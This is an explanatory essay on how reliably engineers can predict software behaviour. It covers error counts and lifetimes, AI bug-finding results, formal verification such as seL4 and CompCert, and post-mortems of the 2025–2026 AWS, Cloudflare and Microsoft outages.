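Testers can also plant errors and see how many a search finds. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, did this in the August 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, where teams' AI systems had to find and repair vulnerabilities on their own. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the code had 54 million lines and 70 planted vulnerabilities. The systems found 54 (77 percent) and patched 43. Another DARPA page gives the share found as 86 percent, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. The 86 percent figure matches 54 out of 63, which is the number of challenges in the final according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

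The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities, in addition to the planted ones. If they found 77 percent of the real vulnerabilities, as they did of the planted ones, the 54 million lines contained only about 23 real ones, which is hard to believe. One team's tool has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, according to daily.dev, though not necessarily in the same code. The planted vulnerabilities were probably easier to find than the real ones.

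### How long errors last

When kernel developers fix an error, they often record which earlier change caused it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used these records to measure how long 125,183 errors remained in the Linux kernel. The mean was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years, but 13.5 percent lasted more than five years and 4.2 percent more than ten. For software in general, *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a 2017 study by Li and Paxson, which found that in the typical project the median lifetime was 438 days for errors that affected security and longer for other errors.

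These figures exclude every error still in the code. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) notes that some errors existed before the period it studied and others remained after it ended. Qu's data also cover only the roughly 28 percent of kernel fixes that name a cause in the standard form.

That gap makes one of Qu's results doubtful. Of the errors introduced in 2022, 69 percent were repaired within a year, compared with none of those introduced in 2010. Kernel developers surely repaired some of the 2010 errors within a year. Qu's data contain only 1,033 errors from 2010, compared with 11,090 from 2022, probably because developers then seldom recorded the cause of an error they repaired, so the quick repairs are missing. Errors are probably repaired sooner now, but the improvement is much smaller than it appears from Qu's data.

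How long an error lasts depends heavily on its kind. Race conditions, which cause trouble only when two parts of a program run in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average, while uses of a null pointer lasted 2.2 years. Severity may not matter. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) found that it didn't for kernel vulnerabilities, though an Android study it cites found that more severe vulnerabilities lasted longer.

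One error in Qu's data remained from August 2006 to August 2025 in netfilter, the part of the kernel that filters network traffic. Netfilter can list a computer's network connections. If the list is too long for one message, netfilter stops at a connection and saves its place. To keep that connection's record in memory, it adds one to a counter of how many parts of the kernel are using the record. Later it subtracts one, and when the counter reaches zero, the kernel frees the memory.

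In 2006, a developer repaired another error in this code, which could make the program get stuck, and in doing so removed a subtraction. From then on, if the program stopped twice in a row at the same connection, it added one twice but subtracted one only once. The counter never returned to zero, the kernel never freed the memory, and a later cleanup step could wait forever. The repair was to add the first of these lines:

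```
if (ct != last)
    nf_conntrack_get(&ct->ct_general);
```

The second line adds one to the counter. After the repair, the program does this only if the current connection, ct, differs from the one it had already saved. Anyone could have read this code during those 19 years, but the error rarely had any effect. The developer who repaired it had to run a test in a loop for about 20 minutes to trigger it.

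Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it closely. OpenSSL encrypts much of the traffic on the web, and one of its co-founders, Tim Hudson, told Synopsys that reviewing a large codebase isn't very exciting and doesn't attract much attention. In January 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve vulnerabilities that its maintainers hadn't known about. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a post in which the security firm AISLE says its AI system found all twelve.

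### What AI systems have found

In August 2025, Google announced 20 vulnerabilities that its AI system Big Sleep had found. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* lists the affected software, including an XML converter, printer filters and the database Redis. Big Sleep found and reproduced each vulnerability without help, but a Google spokesperson told Dataconomy (2025) that a human expert checks the findings before Google reports them. The total of 20 therefore doesn't show how many false alarms the expert discarded. Attackers can also find an error before the software's maintainers do. Google Cloud credits Big Sleep with helping to identify a vulnerability in the database SQLite that only attackers knew about.

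Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that two successive versions of the Chrome browser fixed 1,072 security errors, more than the previous 23 versions combined. That total includes all security fixes, regardless of how the errors were found, and outside researchers had also sent in more reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025. One error that Google's AI tools found had been in the browser for more than 13 years.

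Anthropic's search used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially made available only to selected organizations. Many of the errors it found were 10 or 20 years old, and the oldest that Anthropic mentions had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

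As of November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview and other Claude models had found in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 94.2 percent of those to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629, or 12 percent. As of May 22, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6 percent, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

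The 94.2 percent doesn't apply to all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the ones that look most serious. The figure also includes errors that others had already reported and errors that maintainers don't intend to fix. Severity is harder to judge than whether an error exists. As of May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 percent to be real, but only 62.4 percent to be high or critical.

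Outsiders have been more skeptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found it strange that so few of the vulnerabilities had been patched and objected to Anthropic withholding the details. Anthropic replies that publishing details before a patch is widely used would endanger users. It also says that some maintainers have asked it to report more slowly because they can't keep up.

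In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared Anthropic's claims with Anthropic's public record of findings. He counted 202 fixed findings and 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, and said this made him question Anthropic's rate of confirmed errors. The 247 are not all false alarms, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and makes a new one. Garrity's figures on severity are stronger evidence. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers.

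The developers of curl saw a similar difference. A report produced with Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team checked them for several hours and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were behavior that curl's documentation already described. Of the 45 reports from another AI scan of curl, described by Stenberg, five were about vulnerabilities, 36 were about ordinary bugs and four were false alarms. So 91 percent were about real errors, but only 11 percent were about vulnerabilities.

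### Errors and the five tests

An error is a mismatch between what a program does and what somebody intended, and only some errors come from misunderstanding. Suppose a programmer at the delivery company limits tips to $10 by typing 1000 instead of 10000. The programmer knows what the line should do and has made a slip. A programmer who writes a suggested tip as 0500 has a false belief about the language, much like one who doesn't know that a check relies on undefined behavior. The negative tip arose because nobody had decided what should happen when a voucher is worth more than the order. A count of 15,000 errors includes all three kinds, so it doesn't measure how many things programmers failed to understand.

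Once somebody has found an error, engineers can usually explain and repair it. *SoK* (2026) examined 6,946 repaired kernel errors that an automated testing system had reported, and found a median of 35 days from the first crash to the patch. Race conditions were among the quickest to repair, although they went undetected longest in Qu's data. The two studies cover different sets of errors, but the contrast suggests that an error that is very hard to anticipate can still be easy to explain. Engineers also don't usually need the person who made the mistake. In Qu's data, someone else made the repair in 70 percent of cases.

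This evidence is biased because *SoK* includes only errors that developers repaired. Of those, 13 percent took more than a year to repair. *Empirical Notes on the Interaction Between Continuous Kernel Fuzzing and Development* (2019) counted more than 800 unresolved crashes in four operating system kernels, many of them reported long before. A shortage of people may explain much of the delay, as it does for Anthropic's reports. Some explanations of errors are also incomplete. In January 2024, a netfilter developer noticed that the code didn't check certain lengths. He added a check, though he hadn't managed to make the program crash. A year later, a security researcher found a way around the check, and the developers had to repair the code again.

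High error counts are stronger evidence against engineers' ability to predict what software will do. For 19 years, netfilter failed to free its memory in one rare case, so anyone who relied on its intended behavior to predict that it would was wrong about that case. But most predictions are about common cases, and at 0.5 errors per thousand lines, 1,999 out of 2,000 lines contain no known error.

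Engineers can rule out a behavior only if they are right about the rare cases too. If the delivery company repairs all 70 errors its two engineers found, it can explain each of those. But if the estimate is right, about 30 errors it hasn't found remain, and any of them might charge a customer twice for the same tip.

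## How far can engineers prove what a program does?

The delivery company could try to prove that the app never charges a customer twice, without having to find every other error in the app. In this approach, called formal verification, engineers write a mathematically precise specification and then prove that the program meets it on every possible input.

### A proof about three lines

A specification for the tip calculation might require the tip to be from 0 to 10,000 cents, whatever the order total and the percentage. To check the app's two lines against it, call the result of the first line t. If t is above 10,000, the second line replaces it with 10,000, which meets the specification. Otherwise, the second line leaves t unchanged. The tip then meets the specification if t is from 0 to 10,000, but violates it if t is below 0.

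So the proof fails, and it fails on the oversized voucher that costs the driver a dollar. A third line repairs the program:

```
tip = order_total * tip_percent / 100
if tip > 10000: tip = 10000
if tip < 0: tip = 0
```

Every number falls into one of the three cases, and the app now gives the right result in all three. Testing can't establish this because there are too many possible inputs. If the app stores the order total in 64 bits and the percentage runs from 0 to 100, there are about 1.9 × 10^21 of them. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 59,000 years to try them all, and a tester who tried a few thousand ordinary orders would probably never see a negative tip.

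The specification is weak, though, because a program that sets every tip to zero also meets it. A better one would also require the tip to equal the chosen percentage of the order total, rounded down, whenever that amount is within the limits. Even this leaves open whether the order total is the price before or after a discount, so a fully verified program might still pay $3.60 to the driver who expected $4.

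Proofs about real programs are too long for people to check reliably. Engineers therefore write them in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic and earlier steps. Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are examples.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. It provides only the most basic services of an operating system, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs, and almost all device drivers run outside it. The paper *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, with a proof of 200,000 lines in Isabelle. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on work specific to seL4 and the rest on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

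The team described the kernel at three levels. The top level is an abstract specification of what each operation does. For example, it allows the kernel to choose any ready program to run next. The middle level adds a method for choosing, in which programs take turns in order of priority. The lowest level is the C code. The team proved that every step the C code can take corresponds to a step the middle level allows, and that every step the middle level allows corresponds to one the top level allows. So no sequence of steps, however long, can take the C code outside the abstract specification. The proof holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, even if they are malicious.

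Most of the work went into invariants, statements that must remain true whatever the kernel does. For example, a reference to an object must always lead to an object of the expected kind. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and each new feature has to preserve them all. This proof makes changes safer, but some take much longer. Adding a simple operation took a day of programming and less than a week of proof. Another change affected less than 5 percent of the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the kernel and took about a year to verify again.

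Student projects and an effort to adapt the kernel to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code. Verification found another 144, many of them typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification. Even these could often crash the kernel or let an attacker in.

If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can never crash, enter an infinite loop or use a null pointer, the mistake behind the Linux vulnerability of the same year. In 2009 the assumptions included the correctness of the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the binary in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. Engineers no longer have to trust the compiler on some processors, as seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains. They still have to trust the hardware, and the proof that secrets don't leak doesn't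 cover leaks through the time an operation takes.

The seL4 project reports no violation of the specification in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Unverified software of that size with 0.5 errors per thousand lines would have about five errors. This is the developers' own account, but they also report defects in every kind of kernel code that the proof doesn't cover, including the startup code and code that relied on wrong assumptions about the compiler or hardware.

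### Compilers with and without a proof

The assumption that compilers are correct was a large one. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program avoids undefined behavior, so the C standard allows only one result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the binaries and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that built that binary was probably wrong.

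Researchers who tested compilers reported more than 325 errors over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning. For example, the GCC included in one version of Linux compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 to return true.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), this took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Csmith found six errors in CompCert's unverified front end, the part that first reads the source code, that led to wrong code. Two other errors came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold a number below −32,768.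 The description left out this limit because its writers expected the next tool to catch such numbers, which it did.

The researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in the verified middle of the compiler and found none, though all the other compilers had errors in that part. Csmith's programs contained no text or decimal fractions, so the search didn't cover all of C. But all the compilers faced the same kind of test, so the proof is a much more likely explanation for the difference than luck.

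### Errors outside the proof

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network and can fail separately. Their developers proved that the computers follow complicated rules for keeping their copies of the data consistent. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested the systems for more than eight months and found 16 errors (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017).

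| Where the error was | Errors |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and libraries | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Rules for keeping data consistent | 0 |

Verdi regularly saved a copy of its data to disk, but erased the old copy before the new one was safely written, so a crash in between left neither. In another case, the proof didn't cover memory use, and a function generated from verified code ran out of memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

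One of the specification errors was in IronFleet, which ignores a request that arrives a second time, although its specification didn't require this. An error of this kind could let a customer pay the same tip twice. When the researchers changed seven lines to disable the feature, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider ignoring repeated requests part of the property they had set out to prove. Two of the errors in the tools were more serious, since they could make a tool accept an incorrect program.

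Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers looked mainly at the boundary of what the proofs covered. But they also specifically searched the consistency rules, where unverified systems often have errors, and found none.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes random tests of a version of zlib, a data compression library, that had been verified with the proof assistant Lean. According to the passage quoted by Mason (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application itself. The tests found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover, one of them in the code that Lean supplies to run its programs. Proof assistants can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how an error in Lean made a bogus short proof of the theorem appear to pass. The developers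 of Isabelle, another proof assistant, limit this risk by keeping the part that everyone must trust small. A separate program can also recheck Isabelle's proofs.

### Limits of proof

Even a perfect proof assistant could not settle every question about every program. Suppose a tool called Judge could correctly report whether any given program ever charges a customer twice. A programmer could write a program called Contrary that runs Judge on Contrary itself. If Judge reports that Contrary never charges twice, Contrary charges twice. Otherwise, Contrary charges once and stops. Judge's report is wrong either way, so no such tool can exist. In 1936, Alan Turing used a similar argument to show that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop.

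This matters less in practice because engineers only need proofs about their own programs and can write those programs to make proof easier. For example, the seL4 team avoided several C features, let device signals interrupt the kernel only at a few chosen points, and verified the kernel only for single-processor computers.

Missing specifications are a greater obstacle. Yang and colleagues thought verification tools would miss many compiler errors because the specifications were "never written down in a precise way, if they were written down at all". Compilers at least have a published language standard. For the delivery app, someone would first have to decide what should happen in thousands of cases that nobody has considered. Other programs may also depend on behavior that no specification mentions. A written specification can itself contain bugs, and Klein and colleagues concede that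 a cynic could call their result a proof that the kernel has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the specification is a third the size of the C code and much simpler to reason about.

Proofs also take a lot of work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that seL4 needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of C. At that rate, the 32.4 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 74,000 person-years, or 41,000 excluding work on reusable tools. The real figure would probably be higher, since a larger kernel has more parts that can break an invariant. Kleppmann argues that for most systems the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of proving their absence, and that users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway.

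### Cheaper proofs with AI

Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification common. A proof assistant rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it, so engineers can use an AI system's proof without trusting the system.

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the proofs of the seL4 kernel and tested it on 660 theorems whose proofs they had held back. It proved 341 of them, or 52 percent, compared with a previous best of 27 percent on a different set of theorems. But people had already stated these theorems and worked out the definitions and supporting results that the model received, so the model did much less than half the work of verifying the kernel.

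Lean (2026) describes how Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for contracts on blockchains. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, which is roughly four times as long. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but new proof strategies still required human insight. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* similarly reports that Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert as its "project manager".

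Some claimed savings in human work are far larger. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI models translated 1,276 textbook statements into Lean and proved the translations correct, and that this took about two person-days of human work. The company estimates that it would otherwise have taken more than two and a half person-years. In mathematics, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to check one 166-page paper in Lean, compared with OpenAI's 17 hours. That estimate relies on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of a textbook.

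In both of these cases, the goal was already written down. The textbook determined what counted as a correct translation, and the paper stated its own theorem. A company that wants to verify a delivery app has no such text, but AI can draft the specification too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that wrote specifications for three existing codebases, proved more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. But a proof assistant can't check whether a drafted specification matches what people want. If an agent reads the two lines of the tipping app and concludes that tips may be negative, it can prove that the app meets this specification even though the driver will still lose a dollar.

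### What engineers can rule out

Engineers can sometimes rule out a behavior in conventional software. In its verified configurations, the seL4 kernel passes the most demanding of the five tests. Its engineers can rule out a crash or an infinite loop in the kernel and list the assumptions this depends on. Few programs come close to passing this test, and seL4's verified code is about 0.03 percent the size of the Linux kernel's.

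Researchers have also proved properties of trained neural networks, though these properties are usually much narrower. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on eight teams whose tools competed on 25 sets of problems. A typical problem in this field is to prove that no input within a certain range can produce a certain output, for example that no slight change to one photograph of a stop sign makes a network classify it as something else. A classic set of problems concerns networks of only 300 units that help aircraft avoid collisions. Current tools can handle larger networks, but these are still far smaller than commercial language models. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful answers would require not only tools that work on larger networks but also a mathematical definition of which answers are harmful.

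## Why do large distributed systems fail in ways their builders did not foresee?

The seL4 proof covers only single-processor computers, but the delivery app runs on customers' phones, drivers' phones and a few hundred servers, and depends on the payment company's computers.

When a program calls a function on its own computer, it normally gets a result or an error. Over a network, it may get no reply at all. Suppose one of the delivery company's servers sends the payment company a request to charge a $4 tip and gets no reply for five seconds. The request may have been lost, or the payment company's computer may have crashed before making the charge. That computer may instead have made the charge and crashed before replying, or it may be slow. The server can't tell which of these happened. If it resends the request, the customer may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the driver may not get the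 tip.

Events can also happen in many orders. If two computers carry out ten steps each, their steps can interleave in 184,756 ways. If a third computer also carries out ten steps, there are about 5.55 trillion ways. Most of these orders give the same result, so a tester may never come across one that gives a different result.

### A race condition in four steps

Suppose a driver has a balance of $50 when two customers tip at almost the same moment, one $3 and the other $4. A separate server handles each tip by reading the balance, adding the tip and saving the total.

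| Step | Server A ($3 tip) | Server B ($4 tip) | Saved balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads $50 | | $50 |
| 2 | | reads $50 | $50 |
| 3 | saves $53 | | $53 |
| 4 | | saves $54 | $54 |

The balance should be $57, but the $3 tip has disappeared. These four steps can happen in six orders, and four of them lose a tip. The other two are far more common in practice, because a server takes only a few thousandths of a second to read and save a balance, and two tips for one driver seldom arrive that close together. A tester who sends one tip at a time will never see the error.

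The usual fix is a lock, which makes server B wait until server A has finished with the balance. But programmers have to notice that they need one, and each server's code looks correct when read on its own.

### Amazon's missing address

A race condition started one of the largest outages of 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. Many of its services rely on its database, DynamoDB, which programs find through DNS, the internet's directory for translating names into numerical addresses. The race condition left DynamoDB's entry in that directory empty, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025).

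Two kinds of program keep the entry up to date. The Planner regularly writes a plan that says which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of the Enactor, in separate locations, then put the plans into effect independently of one another, so that the work continues if one copy fails. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last plan applied. On the night of October 19, events took this course (the plan numbers are invented):

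1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the current plan. It is, so A begins to apply it, but runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner writes many newer plans, up to plan 140.
3. Enactor B quickly applies plan 140 everywhere and starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
4. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main entry and replaces plan 140 with plan 100, because its check is out of date.
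5. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100, which is now the current plan.

The deletion removed every address from the entry. It also left the system in an inconsistent state where no Enactor could apply a newer plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Each part of this design has a sensible purpose. The check is meant to stop old plans from replacing new ones, the clean-up removes plans that nobody needs, and the extra Enactors protect against the failure of one. But this race could not have happened with a single Enactor, so a precaution against one kind of failure made another kind possible.

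The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Engineers traced it to DynamoDB's DNS entry by 12:38 a.m. and restored the entry by 2:25 a.m. But the disruption continued until 2:20 p.m. because losing access to the database had caused problems in other systems.

The worst effects were in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A management program in EC2 holds a lease on each physical server and must check on the server every few minutes to keep the lease. EC2 starts new virtual computers only on servers with a current lease. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the management program tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and the program added the failed attempts back to its queue.

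AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies first. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting the management computers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Bronson and colleagues used the name "metastable failure" for a system overload that sustains itself after its original cause has gone.

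Suppose the delivery company's ordering service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. A phone that gets no answer within one second tries again, up to twice. One evening the service freezes for two seconds. In the first second, 800 requests arrive, and in the next, 800 new ones and 800 retries arrive. The service resumes with 2,400 requests waiting. It handles them in order of arrival, at 1,000 a second, and by the time it reaches each one, the phone that sent it has stopped waiting.

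From then on, every order produces three requests, so 2,400 requests arrive each second. The service answers 1,000 of them, all too late, and the queue grows by 1,400 each second. Although the fault lasted only two seconds and the service is working at full speed, no order goes through.

The overload persists because the service spends all its time on requests that phones have abandoned. If it could skip those and answer 1,000 live requests a second, fewer phones would need to retry. In a simple calculation where every live request is equally likely to be answered, the load falls from 2,400 requests a second to about 1,540, then 1,180, then 940. The overload then ends because the load is below what the service can handle.

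Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load below which a system always recovers once the fault is gone:

```
safe load = normal capacity / largest amplification
          = 1,000 / 3 ≈ 333 requests a second
```

With fewer than 333 orders a second, the queue shrinks even if each order produces three requests, because the total stays below 1,000 requests a second. The full formula divides by a second factor if overload also reduces the system's capacity. Between 333 and 1,000 orders a second, the service works well until something overloads it for long enough. To avoid this risk at 800 orders a second, the company would need capacity for 2,400 requests a second, three times what it needs on an ordinary evening.

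Companies therefore run their systems in the risky range on purpose. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90 percent of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, up to 3,000 requests a second reach the database. The requests time out, so the cache doesn't get the answers it needs to refill.

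To find out how common such failures are, the team searched more than 600 public incident reports, according to Huang's (2022) slides. They identified 21 metastable failures, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Retries sustained more than half of them. An engineer's mistake or an undetected bug was a trigger in about 45 percent, a surge in load was a trigger in about 35 percent, and 45 percent had more than one trigger. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgment and marked some cases as only plausible.

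Huang and colleagues observe that engineers often start by repairing the trigger, but that doesn't end a metastable failure. In more than 55 percent of cases, engineers reduced the load directly, for example by refusing some requests.

Microsoft had a similar problem on November 12, 2026, when many customers lost access to their email for almost 24 hours. Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden Windows defect on the gateway servers that connect users to its email service. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, too many tasks queued for the same shared resource, which can happen when programs use locks. A software fix had introduced the defect in July, but it caused no trouble for more than three months. Then nearly 14 percent of gateway capacity was out of service, Teams traffic moved to the same gateway, and North American traffic reached its peak.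 Microsoft says this combination is normal and would have been harmless without the defect.

As servers stopped responding, the system redirected their traffic to the others, which then failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive. When engineers brought servers back, waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them. The outage began at 16:20 UTC, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Microsoft did not establish until 19:20 that the problem was missing servers rather than a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

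### A file with too many lines

Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its software uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing the request features to consider. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in its network. The file normally listed about 60 features. The software set aside memory for 200 and allowed no more.

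Cloudflare (2025) describes how this arrangement failed on November 18. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of some tables that had been hidden. The query that generated the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name but didn't specify the database. This had worked because only one matching table was visible. After the change, the query also returned the columns of the previously hidden tables, and the file grew to more than 200 features. The software detected that the file was too long and reported an error, but the code that received the error stopped the program. Visitors to websites that used Cloudflare saw an error page.

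Cloudflare says the file doubled in size. Doubling about 60 features gives only about 120, and Cloudflare doesn't explain how the file passed 200.

The engineers who changed the permissions had no obvious reason to think about bot detection. Whoever wrote the query had relied on behavior that nobody had guaranteed, like programmers who rely on the order of a hash table. A limit of 200 must have seemed generous for a file of 60 features.

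Errors began at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. But the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on. Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted elsewhere, happened to go down too, and staff suspected an attack. They also spent time on a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the broken software. At 13:37 they were confident that the file was the cause. By 14:30 they had replaced it with an older version, and most traffic was flowing again.

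*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes that year's biggest outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Attacks are not the usual cause of such outages, though it was reasonable for a company that protects websites against attacks to suspect one.

### Untested code for handling errors

The Cloudflare outage resembles many of the failures in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014). The researchers randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used distributed systems for storing and analyzing data. They studied the reports, logs, code and repairs for each failure, and reproduced 73 of them. They called 48 of the 198 catastrophic because all or most users lost normal access or lost data.

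Of these 48 failures, 92 percent came from mishandling an error that need not have been serious and that the software had already detected. Among the other failures, the share was 25 percent. In the delivery app, an error handler of this kind might look like this:

```
try:    charge(card, tip)
except: log("charge failed")    # TODO
```

If the charge fails, the app records the failure and carries on as though the customer had paid. The "TODO" indicates that the programmer meant to finish the code later. In 35 percent of the catastrophic failures, the mistake was about as plain as this. Most of these error handlers ignored the error or only recorded it. Others shut down the whole system over a minor problem, and one contained little more than a "TODO". That one left jobs hanging on 4,000 computers, and a user reported having to log in to each of them to clean up.

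In another 23 percent, finding the mistake required some knowledge of the system, but the handler was so wrong that running it once in a test would have exposed the problem. Simple tests or code reviews could therefore have caught 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. A tester at the delivery company could check the handler above by making one charge fail and looking at the driver's balance.

The remaining 34 percent of catastrophic failures that involved error handling were more complicated. In one, a computer with faulty memory reported that almost every piece of data it read was corrupt. The system accepted the reports without checking them and marked good data as lost for everybody. The programmers had expected reports of this kind, but they hadn't considered that one faulty computer might send so many.

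The other results also make these failures look less mysterious. Although they occurred on large systems, 98 percent of the 198 could be reproduced on three or fewer computers. About three quarters happened every time the same events occurred in the same order, and most of the rest, like the driver's lost tip, depended on timing. In 84 percent, the logs recorded every event that had triggered the failure. Finding those events could still be tedious, since the median failure the researchers reproduced had generated 824 log messages.

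The sample leaves out errors that handlers dealt with correctly, so the results don't show that error handlers usually fail. The results also come from data storage and analysis software, so the shares may differ in other distributed systems. In 77 percent of the 198 cases, the failure required more than one event, and in most of those cases the events had to happen in a particular order. The developers had tested these systems thoroughly, including by deliberately injecting errors, but had not found these sequences.

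### Could anyone have foreseen them?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have accidents nobody foresaw, because their parts interact in ways operators can't see and trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to stop it. The physician Richard Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that every complex system contains many small faults and that disasters happen when several of them combine, so looking for a single root cause is a mistake. Sommerville and colleagues argue in *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* that reductionism, the attempt to understand a system by taking it apart, fails for large software systems.

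Yuan's study supports a more mundane explanation, that programmers neglect ordinary errors. Brooker (2021) also gives this some support, as he thinks the paper that introduced metastable failures overstates their novelty because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew about such problems.

The three outages contain something for both sides:

| Outage | Hard to foresee | Possible to check beforehand |
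|---|---|---|
| AWS, 2025 | One Enactor is delayed until another begins its clean-up | Whether the clean-up can delete the current plan |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | A change of permissions lengthens a file for bot detection | What the software does if the file is too long |
| Microsoft, 2026 | A traffic shift, missing capacity and peak demand set off a hidden defect | Whether load tests include the newest servers |

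Perrow and Cook's claim about combinations is well supported. A company's systems have too many parts for anyone to list every way they might combine, and precautions add more combinations. AWS's extra Enactors made the race condition possible, and Microsoft's system spread the overload by redirecting traffic away from failed servers. Even Yuan's 92 percent figure partly supports Perrow, since error handlers are precautions meant to keep small problems from becoming large ones.

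But engineers can prevent the outage without predicting the combination that causes it. Cloudflare's engineers didn't need to foresee a change of permissions to ask what would happen if the file was too long. Microsoft's load tests mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, but the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. Microsoft could have closed this ordinary gap in testing without knowing when Teams traffic would move.

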